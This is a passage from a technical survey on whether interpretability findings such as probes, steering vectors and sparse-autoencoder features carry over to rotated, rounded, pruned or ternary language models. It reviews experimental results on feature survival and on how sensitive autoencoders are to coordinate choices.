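*Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* (2025) attributes the damage to global rotation spreading outliers into ordinary blocks, which increases those blocks' scales. For example, if one of 4,096 coordinates is 100, a Hadamard rotation of the whole vector adds or subtracts about 1.6 in every coordinate. A rotation within blocks of 32 changes that block's coordinates by about 18 and leaves the other 127 blocks alone. This may not be the full explanation, and Jokar considers the gap unexplained because, under a simple model, both rotations would give the same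 total error in the ideal case. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) found that rotating 128 coordinates (four blocks) at a time worked better for MXFP4 than rotating 32.

Companies now release 4-bit models both with and without rotations. According to Jokar, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking store most of their weights in 4 bits without any rotation and keep sensitive parts, such as attention, in higher precision. DeepSeek's 2026 release rotates the activations in one part of its attention mechanism. Meta released two 4-bit versions of the same Llama model, one with SpinQuant's rotations and one without. By default, llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, rotates stored keys and values before rounding them if the attention head size allows it.

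### Carrying findings over to a rotated copy

Suppose a researcher finds that coordinate 17 of a model's residual stream tracks some property of the text, then opens a copy that QuaRot has rotated. Coordinate 17 of the copy mixes all the original coordinates, each with weight 1/√d or −1/√d. The copy still tracks the property, but along the direction Re₁₇, where e₁₇ is the original axis. Lists of outlier channels, rankings of coordinates by size and measurements of kurtosis also fail to carry over to the copy.

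Findings about directions carry over if the researcher rotates the directions too. A linear probe, for example, detects a property by taking the inner product of the stream h with a learned vector w. Rotating both leaves the result unchanged:

(Rw)·(Rh) = w·h.

In the four-number example, the probe w = (0, 1, 0, 0) gives 0.3 on the original vector. On the rotated vector, the same probe gives 3.55, which is meaningless. The rotated probe, ½(1, −1, 1, −1), applied to the rotated vector gives ½(4.05 − 3.55 + 4.25 − 4.15) = 0.3.

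A sparse autoencoder needs a few more changes. Suppose it computes its feature activations as f = ReLU(A(h − c) + b) and rebuilds the stream as Df + c. On the rotated copy, the researcher replaces A with ARᵀ, D with RD and c with Rc, and leaves b alone. Each feature then has the same activation on every input, so its label still applies. Where the researcher would add a vector v to the original stream to change the model's behaviour, they add Rv to the rotated stream.

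Probes that read the stream after normalisation need one more correction. The original model multiplies the normalised vector n by a diagonal matrix of gains G, but in the rotated copy those gains are part of the weights that follow. The original probe computes w·(Gn), so the probe for the rotated copy has to be RGw.

All this requires knowing R, which a release may not include. If the original model is available, the researcher can estimate R by finding the rotation that best maps the original embeddings onto the copy's. Before rounding, the match is exact, and it determines R uniquely as long as the embeddings span the whole space. Whether the rotation is part of the stored weights also matters, because some methods rotate a vector only just before rounding it and undo the rotation in the next matrix, which leaves the residual stream in its original coordinates.

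Not every part of a QuaRot model changes its axes:

| Part | Axes in the rotated copy |
|---|---|
| Residual stream | Rotated |
| MLP neurons, straight after the activation function | Unchanged |
| MLP activations as they enter the next weight matrix | Rotated |
| Queries and keys before RoPE | Unchanged |
| Stored keys | Rotated within each head |
| Value vectors | Rotated within each head |
| Attention weights and output scores | Unchanged |

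A neuron's incoming weights rotate together with the stream, so its input doesn't change. Neuron 17 in a given layer therefore responds to the same texts in both copies, and its label remains valid. But many tools record MLP neurons at the input to the next weight matrix, which in an ordinary model is the same as recording them after the activation function. A QuaRot model applies an extra Hadamard rotation between those two points, so such a tool would record mixtures of neurons.

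These equalities are exact only before rounding. Rounding also gives the copy's residual stream a privileged basis, because the rounding grid lies along the new axes and rotating again would change the output. QuaRot builds those axes from a fixed matrix and random signs, so there is no reason to expect them to line up with features.

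## Feature readings in rounded and ternary models

Unlike a rotation, rounding changes what a model computes, and no change of coordinates can reverse it. Researchers usually look for features in full-precision models, but many people run versions rounded to 8 or 4 bits. Engineers typically accept a rounded model if its perplexity or benchmark scores stay close to the original's, but these scores don't measure whether a feature found in the original still responds to the same texts.

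### Reading a rounded model with the original's autoencoder

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested this on two open language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For each model, Duan used a frozen, published sparse autoencoder for the original's residual stream. Duan rounded the attention and MLP weights to the nearest grid point, with one scale for each output of a weight matrix, and ran the same text through the original and rounded models. Each feature's score is the correlation across tokens between its activations in the two models. Duan classes features as "survived" if the correlation is above 0.9, "degraded" if it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and "damaged" if it is below 0.5. Features that were active on 0.1% of tokens or fewer in the original model are excluded.

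If rounding adds independent noise to a feature's activation, with a standard deviation r times the feature's own, the correlation is

1/√(1 + r²).

It drops to 0.9 when r is about 0.48, and to 0.5 when r is about 1.7. A surviving feature may therefore contain noise almost half as large as its own variation. These are the results:

| Bits | Pythia: survived | Pythia: damaged | Pythia: change in perplexity | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged | Gemma: change in perplexity |
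|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 0% | +1.0% | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 0% | +2.3% | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 1.0% | +14.7% | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 12.6% | +71.2% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 37.7% | +371.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

Rounding Gemma to 7 bits improved its perplexity, although 18.7% of its features degraded. Duan repeated the perplexity test with overlapping windows of 2,048 tokens, which give the model more context. In this test, 7-bit rounding lowered perplexity by 6.5%, and 6-bit rounding lowered it by 3.5%, although barely half of the features survived at 6 bits. An engineer who looked only at perplexity would prefer either rounded version to the original.

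Gemma's improvement is suspicious because its perplexity was so high before rounding, at 459 in the main test and 46 with the longer windows. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports 410 for the same model, which it calls anomalously high, and 17.7 for the smaller Llama 3.2 1B. If something in the set-up was already impairing Gemma, the small errors from rounding may have happened to offset it. But perplexity can miss degraded features even when it doesn't improve. In Pythia at 7 bits, it rose by only 2.3% while 13.7% of features degraded.

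Survival also depends heavily on which layer the autoencoder reads. The Pythia figures in the table come from layer 4. At layer 2, 99.95% of features survived 6-bit rounding and 94.7% survived 5-bit rounding. Duan takes the layer 2 result as a sign that the finding isn't specific to one place in the model, but at 6 bits almost no features were lost there. Rounding errors build up from layer to layer, which may explain part of the difference, though the two layers also have different autoencoders. The threshold also affects survival. For 6-bit Pythia at layer 4, raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers survival from 80.1% to 44.4%.

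### Which features survive

Duan predicted which features would survive at 6 bits from four statistics of the original model: how rarely a feature fires, its average activation, its peak activation, and the ratio of peak to average. Given one feature that survived and one that didn't, the prediction ranked the survivor higher 92% of the time for Pythia and 97% for Gemma. Peak activation was the best single predictor. In Pythia, 13% of the quarter of features with the lowest peaks survived, compared with 96% of the quarter with the highest. In Gemma, the figures were 5% and 92%.

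Rarity had the largest coefficient in the combined prediction, with rarer features more likely to survive. This may reflect activation strength, because among features with the same average activation over all tokens, rarer ones are stronger when they fire. For example, if the average is 0.1, a feature that fires on 1% of tokens averages 10 when active, while one that fires on 10% averages 1. The coefficients are hard to separate because the logarithm of the peak-to-average ratio is the difference between two of the other predictors. Duan also warns against interpreting them individually.

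Pruning, which deletes weights instead of rounding them, harmed largely the same features. Duan deleted the smallest 16–18% of the weights, which raised perplexity about as much as 6-bit rounding did. Of the features that failed to survive at least one of the two treatments, 86% in Pythia and 79% in Gemma survived neither. In Gemma, pruning harmed 61.4% of features and rounding 48.7%, so 79% is about the highest overlap possible, and almost every feature harmed by rounding was also harmed by pruning.

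A feature's vulnerability thus seems to depend more on the feature than on how the weights change. Adding random noise of the same size to the weights would be a useful third comparison. If noise harmed the same features, the axes of the rounding grid would have little effect on which features fail.

### Lost features and moved features

A low correlation can mean either that the model has lost a feature or that the feature has moved to a different direction, because a frozen autoencoder reads each feature along a fixed direction. In a copy rotated by QuaRot, for example, an autoencoder with unrotated directions would find hardly any surviving features.

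One could train a new autoencoder on the rounded model and match its features with the old ones. Borobia and colleagues did this for pruned models, but their results show that the matching is unreliable. When they trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random starts, fewer than 4% of the features matched. 50–80% matched when one autoencoder was trained on the original model and the other on a lightly pruned version. However, these comparisons used a single reference seed, so the two autoencoders probably had the same random start, which could account for much of the agreement.

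A crosscoder avoids the matching step because it is a single autoencoder trained on two models at once, with one list of features and a separate direction for each feature in each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used this method to compare a Llama model with a Qwen model, which have unrelated coordinates. But *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) warns that many features that crosscoders assign to only one model are shared, so the method could overstate how many features rounding destroys. A simpler test would be to fit a linear map from the rounded model's activations to the original's and apply the frozen autoencoder after the map. If survival rose sharply on new text, many of the features that seemed lost would only have moved.

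The evidence so far suggests that rounding adds noise to a model's vectors more than it moves them all together. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B to the 4-bit NVFP4 format. The vectors entering the output layer turned by 12.5 degrees on average, while their lengths changed by only 3.7%. Each token's vector can turn in its own direction, so this average doesn't show that the whole space rotated. Random noise can have the same effect, since adding a perpendicular error 22% as long as the vector turns it by about 12.5 degrees.

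This geometry also suggests why strong features survive. Qwen3-32B's vectors have 5,120 dimensions. If an error 22% as long as the vector is spread evenly across them, its size along any one direction is only about 0.3% of the vector's length. A feature that contributes 5% of the length hardly changes, while one that contributes 0.3% is hard to distinguish from the error. The same spreading limits changes to next-token scores. The angle between the vector and a given token's output direction changed by only 0.16 degrees on average, and accuracy over six benchmarks fell by 0.43 percentage points. Even so, the most likely next token changed at 8–13% of positions, so benchmark averages can miss changes in both outputs and features.

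In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) found that autoencoders trained on the original GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B reconstructed the pruned models' activations about as well as autoencoders trained on the pruned models. This is indirect evidence that pruning did not move the features far, since retraining should otherwise have helped more.

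But good reconstruction is weak evidence that features survive. When Borobia and colleagues pruned half the weights of Gemma 3 1B, its perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020, so the model was useless. An autoencoder for the original model still missed only 2.4% of the variance in the pruned model's activations, up from 1.1% before pruning. A few very large coordinates, like the outlier channels, could make up most of the variance and hide the loss of nearly everything else.

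### Would gentler rounding help?

Duan's rounding is cruder than most methods in use. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, measured how much this affects accuracy in eight models. They started with the same kind of rounding, which uses one scale per row of a weight matrix, and then gave every block of 128 weights its own scale. The finer scales closed between 33% and 79% of the accuracy gap between 4-bit and 8-bit rounding. GPTQ and AWQ, two popular methods, each added a further improvement only about a fifth as large. At 8 bits, even rounding with one scale per row left the models nearly as accurate as the originals.

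Duan's 8-bit results, with about 99% of features surviving, are therefore probably a fair guide to 8-bit models in use, but the 4-bit results are likely too pessimistic. Comparing weight errors gives a rough estimate of how features would fare in a modern 4-bit format. In Chen and colleagues' NVFP4 model, the rounded weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.9955 to the originals. In Duan's Gemma experiments, the similarity was 0.9805 at 4 bits and 0.9956 at 5 bits. If survival depended only on this error, a modern 4-bit format would do about as well as Duan's 5-bit rounding, under which 27.7% of Gemma's features survived. The models are too different for that number to be reliable, but it suggests that better rounding alone may not prevent feature loss at 4 bits.

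How much a degraded feature matters is also unclear. Borobia and colleagues deleted single features in the original models and found that the features that later survived pruning affected the output no more than the others. Hu and Ramachandran compared the activity of attention heads before and after 4-bit rounding. Tasks with larger changes seemed to lose more accuracy (a correlation of 0.38), but the correlation fell to 0.05 when they controlled for the model and type of task. Duan tested no interventions, so it remains unknown whether steering a rounded model with a degraded feature would still work.

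### Neuron counts before and after rounding

Without an extra rotation, rounding leaves each MLP neuron in its place. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, compared neurons in the first, middle and last layers of several models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. They counted a neuron as salient if its estimated contribution to an answer was more than 80% of the largest contribution in its layer. On yes-or-no questions, they found these totals:

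| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Qwen-3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
| Qwen-7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

Rounding increased the count of salient neurons in the two smallest models and reduced it in Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B. Singh and Sajjad suggest that model size explains this, but Llama-2-7B doesn't fit, and five models are too few to settle it. The count is also sensitive to a single neuron, because the largest contribution sets the cut-off. If the largest contribution is 10, the cut-off is 8 and a neuron contributing 8.1 is salient, but if rounding raises the largest to 10.5, the cut-off becomes 8.4 and the same neuron no longer counts.

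Singh and Sajjad's other measures changed little or inconsistently. The share of "dead" neurons, whose activations stay near zero on all the data, was almost the same at every precision. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the number of strongly correlated neuron pairs in Phi-2 from 907,352 to 781,583, but raised it in Llama-2-7B from 21,644 to 23,315. They conclude that nothing they found should discourage people from rounding models. But these totals are of limited use to an analyst who has labelled particular neurons, because two models can have the same number of salient neurons without sharing any.

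### Weak signals and broken layers

In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared individual neurons and layers, and used GPTQ with a scale for every 128 weights. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for facts, such as the capital of a country. Of the facts that each original model recalled, its 4-bit version got 12–27% wrong and its 2-bit version got essentially all wrong. They argue that the 4-bit and 2-bit models fail in different ways.

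In the first, which they call signal degradation, the model still processes the question in the usual way but with less precision. When the 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B gave a wrong answer, the correct one was usually among its top five. Copying the original model's activation for the last token of the subject (the country's name, say) into an early layer often restored the correct answer, so the later layers still worked. The 50 strongest directions in the activations had a similarity above 0.8 to those in the original model, even on questions that the 4-bit model got wrong. This agrees with Duan's finding that moderate rounding mostly blurs features, though a comparison of 50 strong directions gives little evidence about thousands of weaker features.

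In the second kind of failure, computation collapse, the layers stop working. At 2 bits, the right answer fell thousands of places in the model's ranking, and copying in the original activation for the subject didn't help. More than 30% of the values that control the MLP neurons' gates changed sign. The set of most active neurons also changed, and its overlap with the original set was only about a tenth of their union. Rounding just the first two layers of Llama to 2 bits cut accuracy from 100% to 42% on facts that the 4-bit model recalled correctly, and rounding the first six cut it to 2.5%.

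Zhou and colleagues then tried to repair the models without retraining them. For the 4-bit Llama, they kept the first two layers at 8 bits and amplified the output of the most confident layer. This recovered 75% of the facts that the 4-bit model had lost, and similar repairs recovered 64–81% in the other models. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the test used only questions that the 4-bit model had got wrong and so could not detect correct answers that the repairs spoiled. Such repairs failed at 2 bits.

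An analyst can use this distinction before carrying findings over to a rounded model. If copying the original model's activations into the rounded one restores the right answers, the original's features are at least a reasonable starting point. If it doesn't, the analyst should study the rounded model as a new one. The number of bits alone doesn't determine which case applies, since a better rounding method might avoid collapse at 2 bits.

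### Models trained with three weight values

Some models use very low precision from the start. In BitNet b1.58, the weights of most layers are −1, 0 or 1 (three values carry log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits). During training, the optimiser updates a full-precision copy of the weights, but the network computes with a rounded version. The method divides each weight matrix by its average absolute weight, rounds the results to whole numbers and clips them to the range −1 to 1. For example, the weights (0.9, −0.2, 0.1, −0.6) have an average absolute value of 0.45, so dividing gives (2, −0.44, 0.22, −1.33), and rounding and clipping give (1, 0, 0, −1).

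Unlike a model rounded after training, a ternary model has no full-precision original whose features it could lose, and it might even be easier to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (Li, 2024) tested whether discrete weights lead a network to discrete algorithms that people can follow more easily than sines and cosines. The task was addition modulo 113, and the model was a one-layer transformer the same size as the one Nanda and colleagues had studied. One version had weights of −1 and 1, and another had ternary weights.

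The binary and ternary networks learned much the same kind of solution as a full-precision network. Both showed the same delayed generalisation (grokking), and a few frequencies stood out in their embeddings and outputs. The binary network was harder to analyse, because its frequencies were noisier and a single frequency explained less of each neuron's activity. The ternary network fell between the binary and full-precision ones. Li did not establish whether the networks used the "clock" method, the "pizza" method or a mixture.

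The experiment did not test the hope in the layers that mattered most, the embeddings and output weights. Li couldn't get the network to train with those layers in binary, so they stayed at full precision, and the network could place numbers on circles as freely as an ordinary one. A fully ternary network might have to find another method, if it can learn the task at all.

Li's more general reason for doubt is that a full-precision network can copy any ternary network by using the same weights, so no algorithm is unique to ternary networks. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that 1.58 bits is the lowest precision at which language models can still approximate a broad range of functions. Neither argument settles which solution training will find, and limiting the weights could still make some solutions harder to reach.

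Ternary weights restrict a network's allowed changes of coordinates. Suppose a matrix M turns every ternary matrix into another ternary matrix. Each entry of M must then be −1, 0 or 1, because multiplying M by a matrix with a single 1 in each column gives columns of M. If a row of M had two nonzero entries, multiplying it by a column with matching signs would give 2, which isn't ternary. M can therefore only reorder coordinates and flip their signs. This gives even a residual stream with single-scale normalisation a privileged basis, but it doesn't put features on the axes. Li's measurements of the embeddings can't show whether the circles line up with the axes, because they use the lengths of the frequency components, which rotation doesn't change.

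An informal replication of Elhage and colleagues' toy model with BitNet's low-precision layers produced similar superposition. With 20 features and five hidden dimensions, superposition began at slightly greater sparsity than in the ordinary network. When features were active 3% of the time, the low-precision network mostly arranged them in opposite pairs, while the ordinary one had a less regular arrangement. With 400 features in 30 dimensions, the two networks packed in features at nearly the same rate. The experimenter considered the study too small for firm conclusions.

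A preference for opposite pairs would make sense because ternary weights allow few directions. In two dimensions there are only eight, spaced 45 degrees apart. Five features can't form a regular pentagon, which needs 72-degree spacing, but opposite pairs are always available. In five dimensions there are 242 directions, so the restriction loosens quickly as a layer gets wider.

If low-precision weights help with interpretation, their zeros may matter more than their having few possible values. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most weights to be zero, which left each neuron with only a few connections. The resulting circuits were much easier to follow, and many of their neurons matched recognisable concepts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many individual nonzero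 weights in such models also have an explanation, which is not true of ordinary models. However, this sparsity makes models less capable, and Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

BitNet's rounding rule produces far fewer zeros. If the full-precision weights follow a Gaussian distribution, about 31% of them round to zero, so a neuron with 1,000 inputs keeps nearly 700 connections. Tests on ternary language models would be more informative than these estimates. Li suggested checking whether ternary models have the same attention circuits for learning from context as ordinary models, but no one seems to have published such a test on a BitNet model.

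## What sparse autoencoders assume about the space they read

Researchers who ask whether rounding damages a model's features first need a list of those features. Most get it from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), so their conclusions depend on what an SAE can find. SAEs suit the residual stream because they don't need meaningful coordinate axes, but they do need a way of measuring length, which the network doesn't always provide.

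### Rotation leaves the features alone

An SAE computes feature activations f = ReLU(A(h − c) + b) and rebuilds the representation h as ĥ = Df + c, where each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty on the activations. Every column of D must have length 1. Otherwise, the SAE could lower the penalty by making the columns longer and the activations smaller, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

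If a rotation R turns h into Rh, the SAE can turn with it. As in a copy made by QuaRot, replacing A with ARᵀ, D with RD and c with Rc keeps every activation the same. The error becomes R(h − ĥ), which has the same length as before, and the columns of RD still have length 1. Every SAE for the original representation therefore has a rotated twin with exactly the same loss. (Training might not find the twin from the same starting weights, since most researchers train SAEs with Adam, which does depend on the coordinates.)

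Cunningham and colleagues found that SAE features in the residual stream scored as more interpretable than the coordinate axes, random directions or principal components. The advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4, independent component analysis scored about as well, and in the final layer the SAE scored little better than any of the alternatives.

### Stretching changes them

Attention values allow more than rotations: any invertible change of coordinates will do, as long as the head's output matrix undoes it.

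Take a head with two-dimensional values and two features, one stored as (3, 0) and the other as (0, 0.4). Each is rarely active, and they never occur together. Set λ to 1 and c to zero. If D contains the right direction for a feature of size a, the loss when that feature is active is

(a − f)² + λf,

which is lowest at f = a − λ/2, or at f = 0 if a is below λ/2. The first feature gets an activation of 2.5. The second gets 0, because leaving it out costs only 0.16, while reconstructing it perfectly would cost 0.4. Now stretch or shrink the axes and let the output matrix compensate:

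| Change to the values | Stored features | SAE activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0) and (0, 0.4) | 2.5 and 0 |
| Second axis × 10 | (3, 0) and (0, 4) | 2.5 and 3.5 |
| First axis ÷ 10, second axis × 10 | (0.3, 0) and (0, 4) | 0 and 3.5 |

All three networks compute the same function, but the SAE finds only the first feature in one, both features in another, and only the second feature in the last. With a smaller λ, the SAE would find both features in this example. But on real activations, SAEs always leave something out, and the scale of each direction influences what they leave out.

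Yao and colleagues give the general rule for a change of coordinates M. Replacing the encoder A with AM⁻¹ and the decoder D with MD keeps every feature activation the same, but the reconstruction error becomes M(h − ĥ). M preserves the length of every possible error only if it is a rotation or reflection.

Stretching can also merge or separate features. The directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) are only 11 degrees apart, so an SAE with few spare features could reconstruct both from (1, 0) and miss 1% of their squared length. Stretching the second axis tenfold turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. A single direction then misses at least half of their combined squared length.

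The same problem affects an SAE that reads ReLU neurons, since each neuron's scale is arbitrary. The residual stream is a better case because its normalisation fixes lengths. But a direction's length only measures how much it contributes to the normalisation, so a direction can be long even if no later layer uses it.

Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by variance, so it has the same weakness. If the variances along two axes are 9 and 1, stretching the second axis by ten makes them 9 and 100 and reverses the ranking. The same stretch lowers the cosine similarity of the two directions 11 degrees apart from 0.98 to 0. In Yao and colleagues' list of common measures, the rank of a set of activations, the subspace they span and canonical correlation analysis are unaffected by any invertible change of coordinates.

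Comparing a probe with a steering vector is especially risky because the two transform differently. A steering vector v, which an analyst adds to the representation, becomes Mv, while a probe w must become M⁻ᵀw to give the same readings. Suppose both are (1, 1). Stretching the second axis by a factor of ten changes the steering vector to (1, 10) and the probe to (1, 0.1). Their cosine similarity drops from 1 to about 0.2, although the steering vector still has the same effect and the probe still gives the same readings.

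Yao and colleagues accept that the lengths and angles in a trained network are facts about that particular network, but they say these facts belong to the weights and the training run, not to the function the network computes. Anyone who wants to generalise from them has to show that they recur in other runs.

### Choosing an inner product

If the network doesn't fix lengths and angles, the analyst can choose an inner product, the rule that defines them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposed one for the last step of a language model. In that step, the model scores each token y by the inner product of its final vector h with the token's output vector γ(y), and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that all the probabilities stay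 the same if the same vector is subtracted from every γ(y), the results are multiplied by any invertible matrix M, and h is multiplied by M⁻ᵀ.

Their idea is that concepts which can vary freely of each other, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, should be at right angles. They call an inner product with this property a causal inner product. The usual version uses the covariance matrix Σ of the output vectors:

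⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v.

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) notes that this is the ordinary inner product after multiplying every vector by Σ^(−1/2). That step, called whitening, makes the output vectors vary equally in all directions.

Suppose the output vectors are random mixtures of two independent, equally variable concepts, one along u = (1, 0) and the other along v = (1, 1). By ordinary geometry they are 45 degrees apart. Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), so

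uᵀΣ⁻¹v = (1, −1)·(1, 1) = 0.

The two concepts are at right angles under the new rule. A change of coordinates M makes no difference, because Σ becomes MΣMᵀ and M cancels:

(Mu)ᵀ(MΣMᵀ)⁻¹(Mv) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v.

Stretching changes a concept's direction among the output vectors differently from its direction among the model's final vectors. According to *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), Park, Choe and Veitch also use the inner product to convert the first direction, u, into the second. When the inner product is based on the covariance matrix Σ, the second direction is Σ⁻¹u.

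In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) doubt that the evidence can show whether the model itself uses this geometry. They argue that results about right angles between concepts are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of around ±0.016. Whitening can also push vectors towards right angles. Golechha and colleagues also consider the definition too permissive, since it would allow a rule that puts any two different vectors at right angles. The causal inner product is therefore a consistent convention for the output layer, but there is little evidence that it is the correct one. It doesn't cover attention values, which have no list of token vectors from which to compute Σ.

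However, one can whiten any layer's activations, which gives them the same variance in every direction. Two versions of a layer that differ by an invertible matrix then differ only by a rotation, so an SAE trained entirely on whitened activations would find the same features in all three networks of the attention-value example. But those features would depend on the texts used to measure the variance, and a direction containing mostly noise would count as much as any other.

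Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tried something close to this on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They applied the L1 penalty to features of the whitened activations but measured reconstruction error in the original space, so their method still depends on the original lengths. For ReLU SAEs, whitening lowered the share of variance explained from 81% to 77%, but it raised the accuracy of single-feature probes from 76% to 81% and made a spurious correlation easier to remove by deleting features. SAEs that keep only the k largest activations (TopK) gained as much on the probes but not on the other tests. The choice of lengths evidently affects the results, and the SAE that reconstructs best isn't necessarily the most useful.

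### Different seeds, different features

Even once lengths are settled, there may be no single correct list of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no feature in the list splits into smaller ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether SAEs find the same features each time they are trained. They trained two TopK SAEs with about 33,000 features each on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They paired features across the two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too. Only 42% of the features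 were shared. When they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

Many of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. A single SAE can therefore miss interpretable features that another run finds.

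Defenders of SAEs can point to the activation function. Paulo and Belrose themselves found more overlap with ReLU and an L1 penalty, and they cite earlier work on smaller SAEs of this kind in which more than 90% of features matched. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the question on a larger scale, with 96 TopK SAEs for one layer of GPT-2. They call a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contain a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% do. These are their results for SAEs with 16,384 features and similar numbers of active features:

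| SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The SAEs with the most stable features reconstructed the activations worst. In the TopK SAEs, more training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

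The unstable features also mattered less. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. To allow for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Deleting the unstable ones still had much less effect on the reconstruction and on the model's predictions. A change of seed may therefore matter little to an analyst who studies a model's main features, but someone looking for a rare feature can't assume that one SAE will contain it.

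### Unstable features in a stable subspace

A feature that does not reappear may not be an error. The seven SAE directions that cover a circle of weekdays could be at other angles and work nearly as well, at least if the concept varies continuously. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to capture such a concept, either with a group of directions that together span it or with a set of landmark points along it. In both cases, many different sets of directions or points can be equally good.

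Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. They also found the plane but divided it differently, so a feature within it had only about a one-in-four chance of reappearing in another SAE.

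GPT-2 shows a similar pattern. The unstable features of one SAE spread over about 60–65% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. The main directions of the subspace containing these unstable features describe the unstable features of other SAEs nearly as well as those of the original SAE. Subspaces this large would overlap considerably by chance, so the plane in the artificial data is much clearer evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues say they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

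Their results also suggest a practical way to reduce instability. They pooled the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, built a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features.

But agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds can't validate the measure of length, because they all use the same one. In the attention-value example, every SAE would find the first feature in one network and the second in another. One could test for this by stretching the values of a real attention head, compensating in the output matrix, training new SAEs and checking whether the old features reappear.

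### Larger dictionaries and composite features

Leask and colleagues tested the other two requirements, completeness and atomicity, by comparing eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features. Some features from a larger SAE improved the reconstruction when added to a smaller one, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had a feature for "make sure", but the closest feature in the 768-feature SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3.

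Larger SAEs fill gaps, but they also combine features. Suppose a model represents colours and shapes along perpendicular directions, and an input shows a blue square, with both features at size 1. An SAE with separate features for "blue" and "square" incurs an L1 penalty of 2λ, while one with a "blue square" feature along the diagonal between them incurs only 1.41λ. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can represent them all with six features, but a larger one can lower its loss by learning a feature for each of the nine combinations, even if colour and shape are independent.

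Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time.

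The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. A sensible split also doesn't show that the network uses the parts separately, since a later layer might well respond to Einstein as a whole. The better-supported conclusion is that the list of features depends on the size of the SAE, and Leask and colleagues advise choosing the size that suits the task. They studied two language models and didn't include the largest SAEs. They leave open whether canonical features exist.

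### The SAE's own activation function

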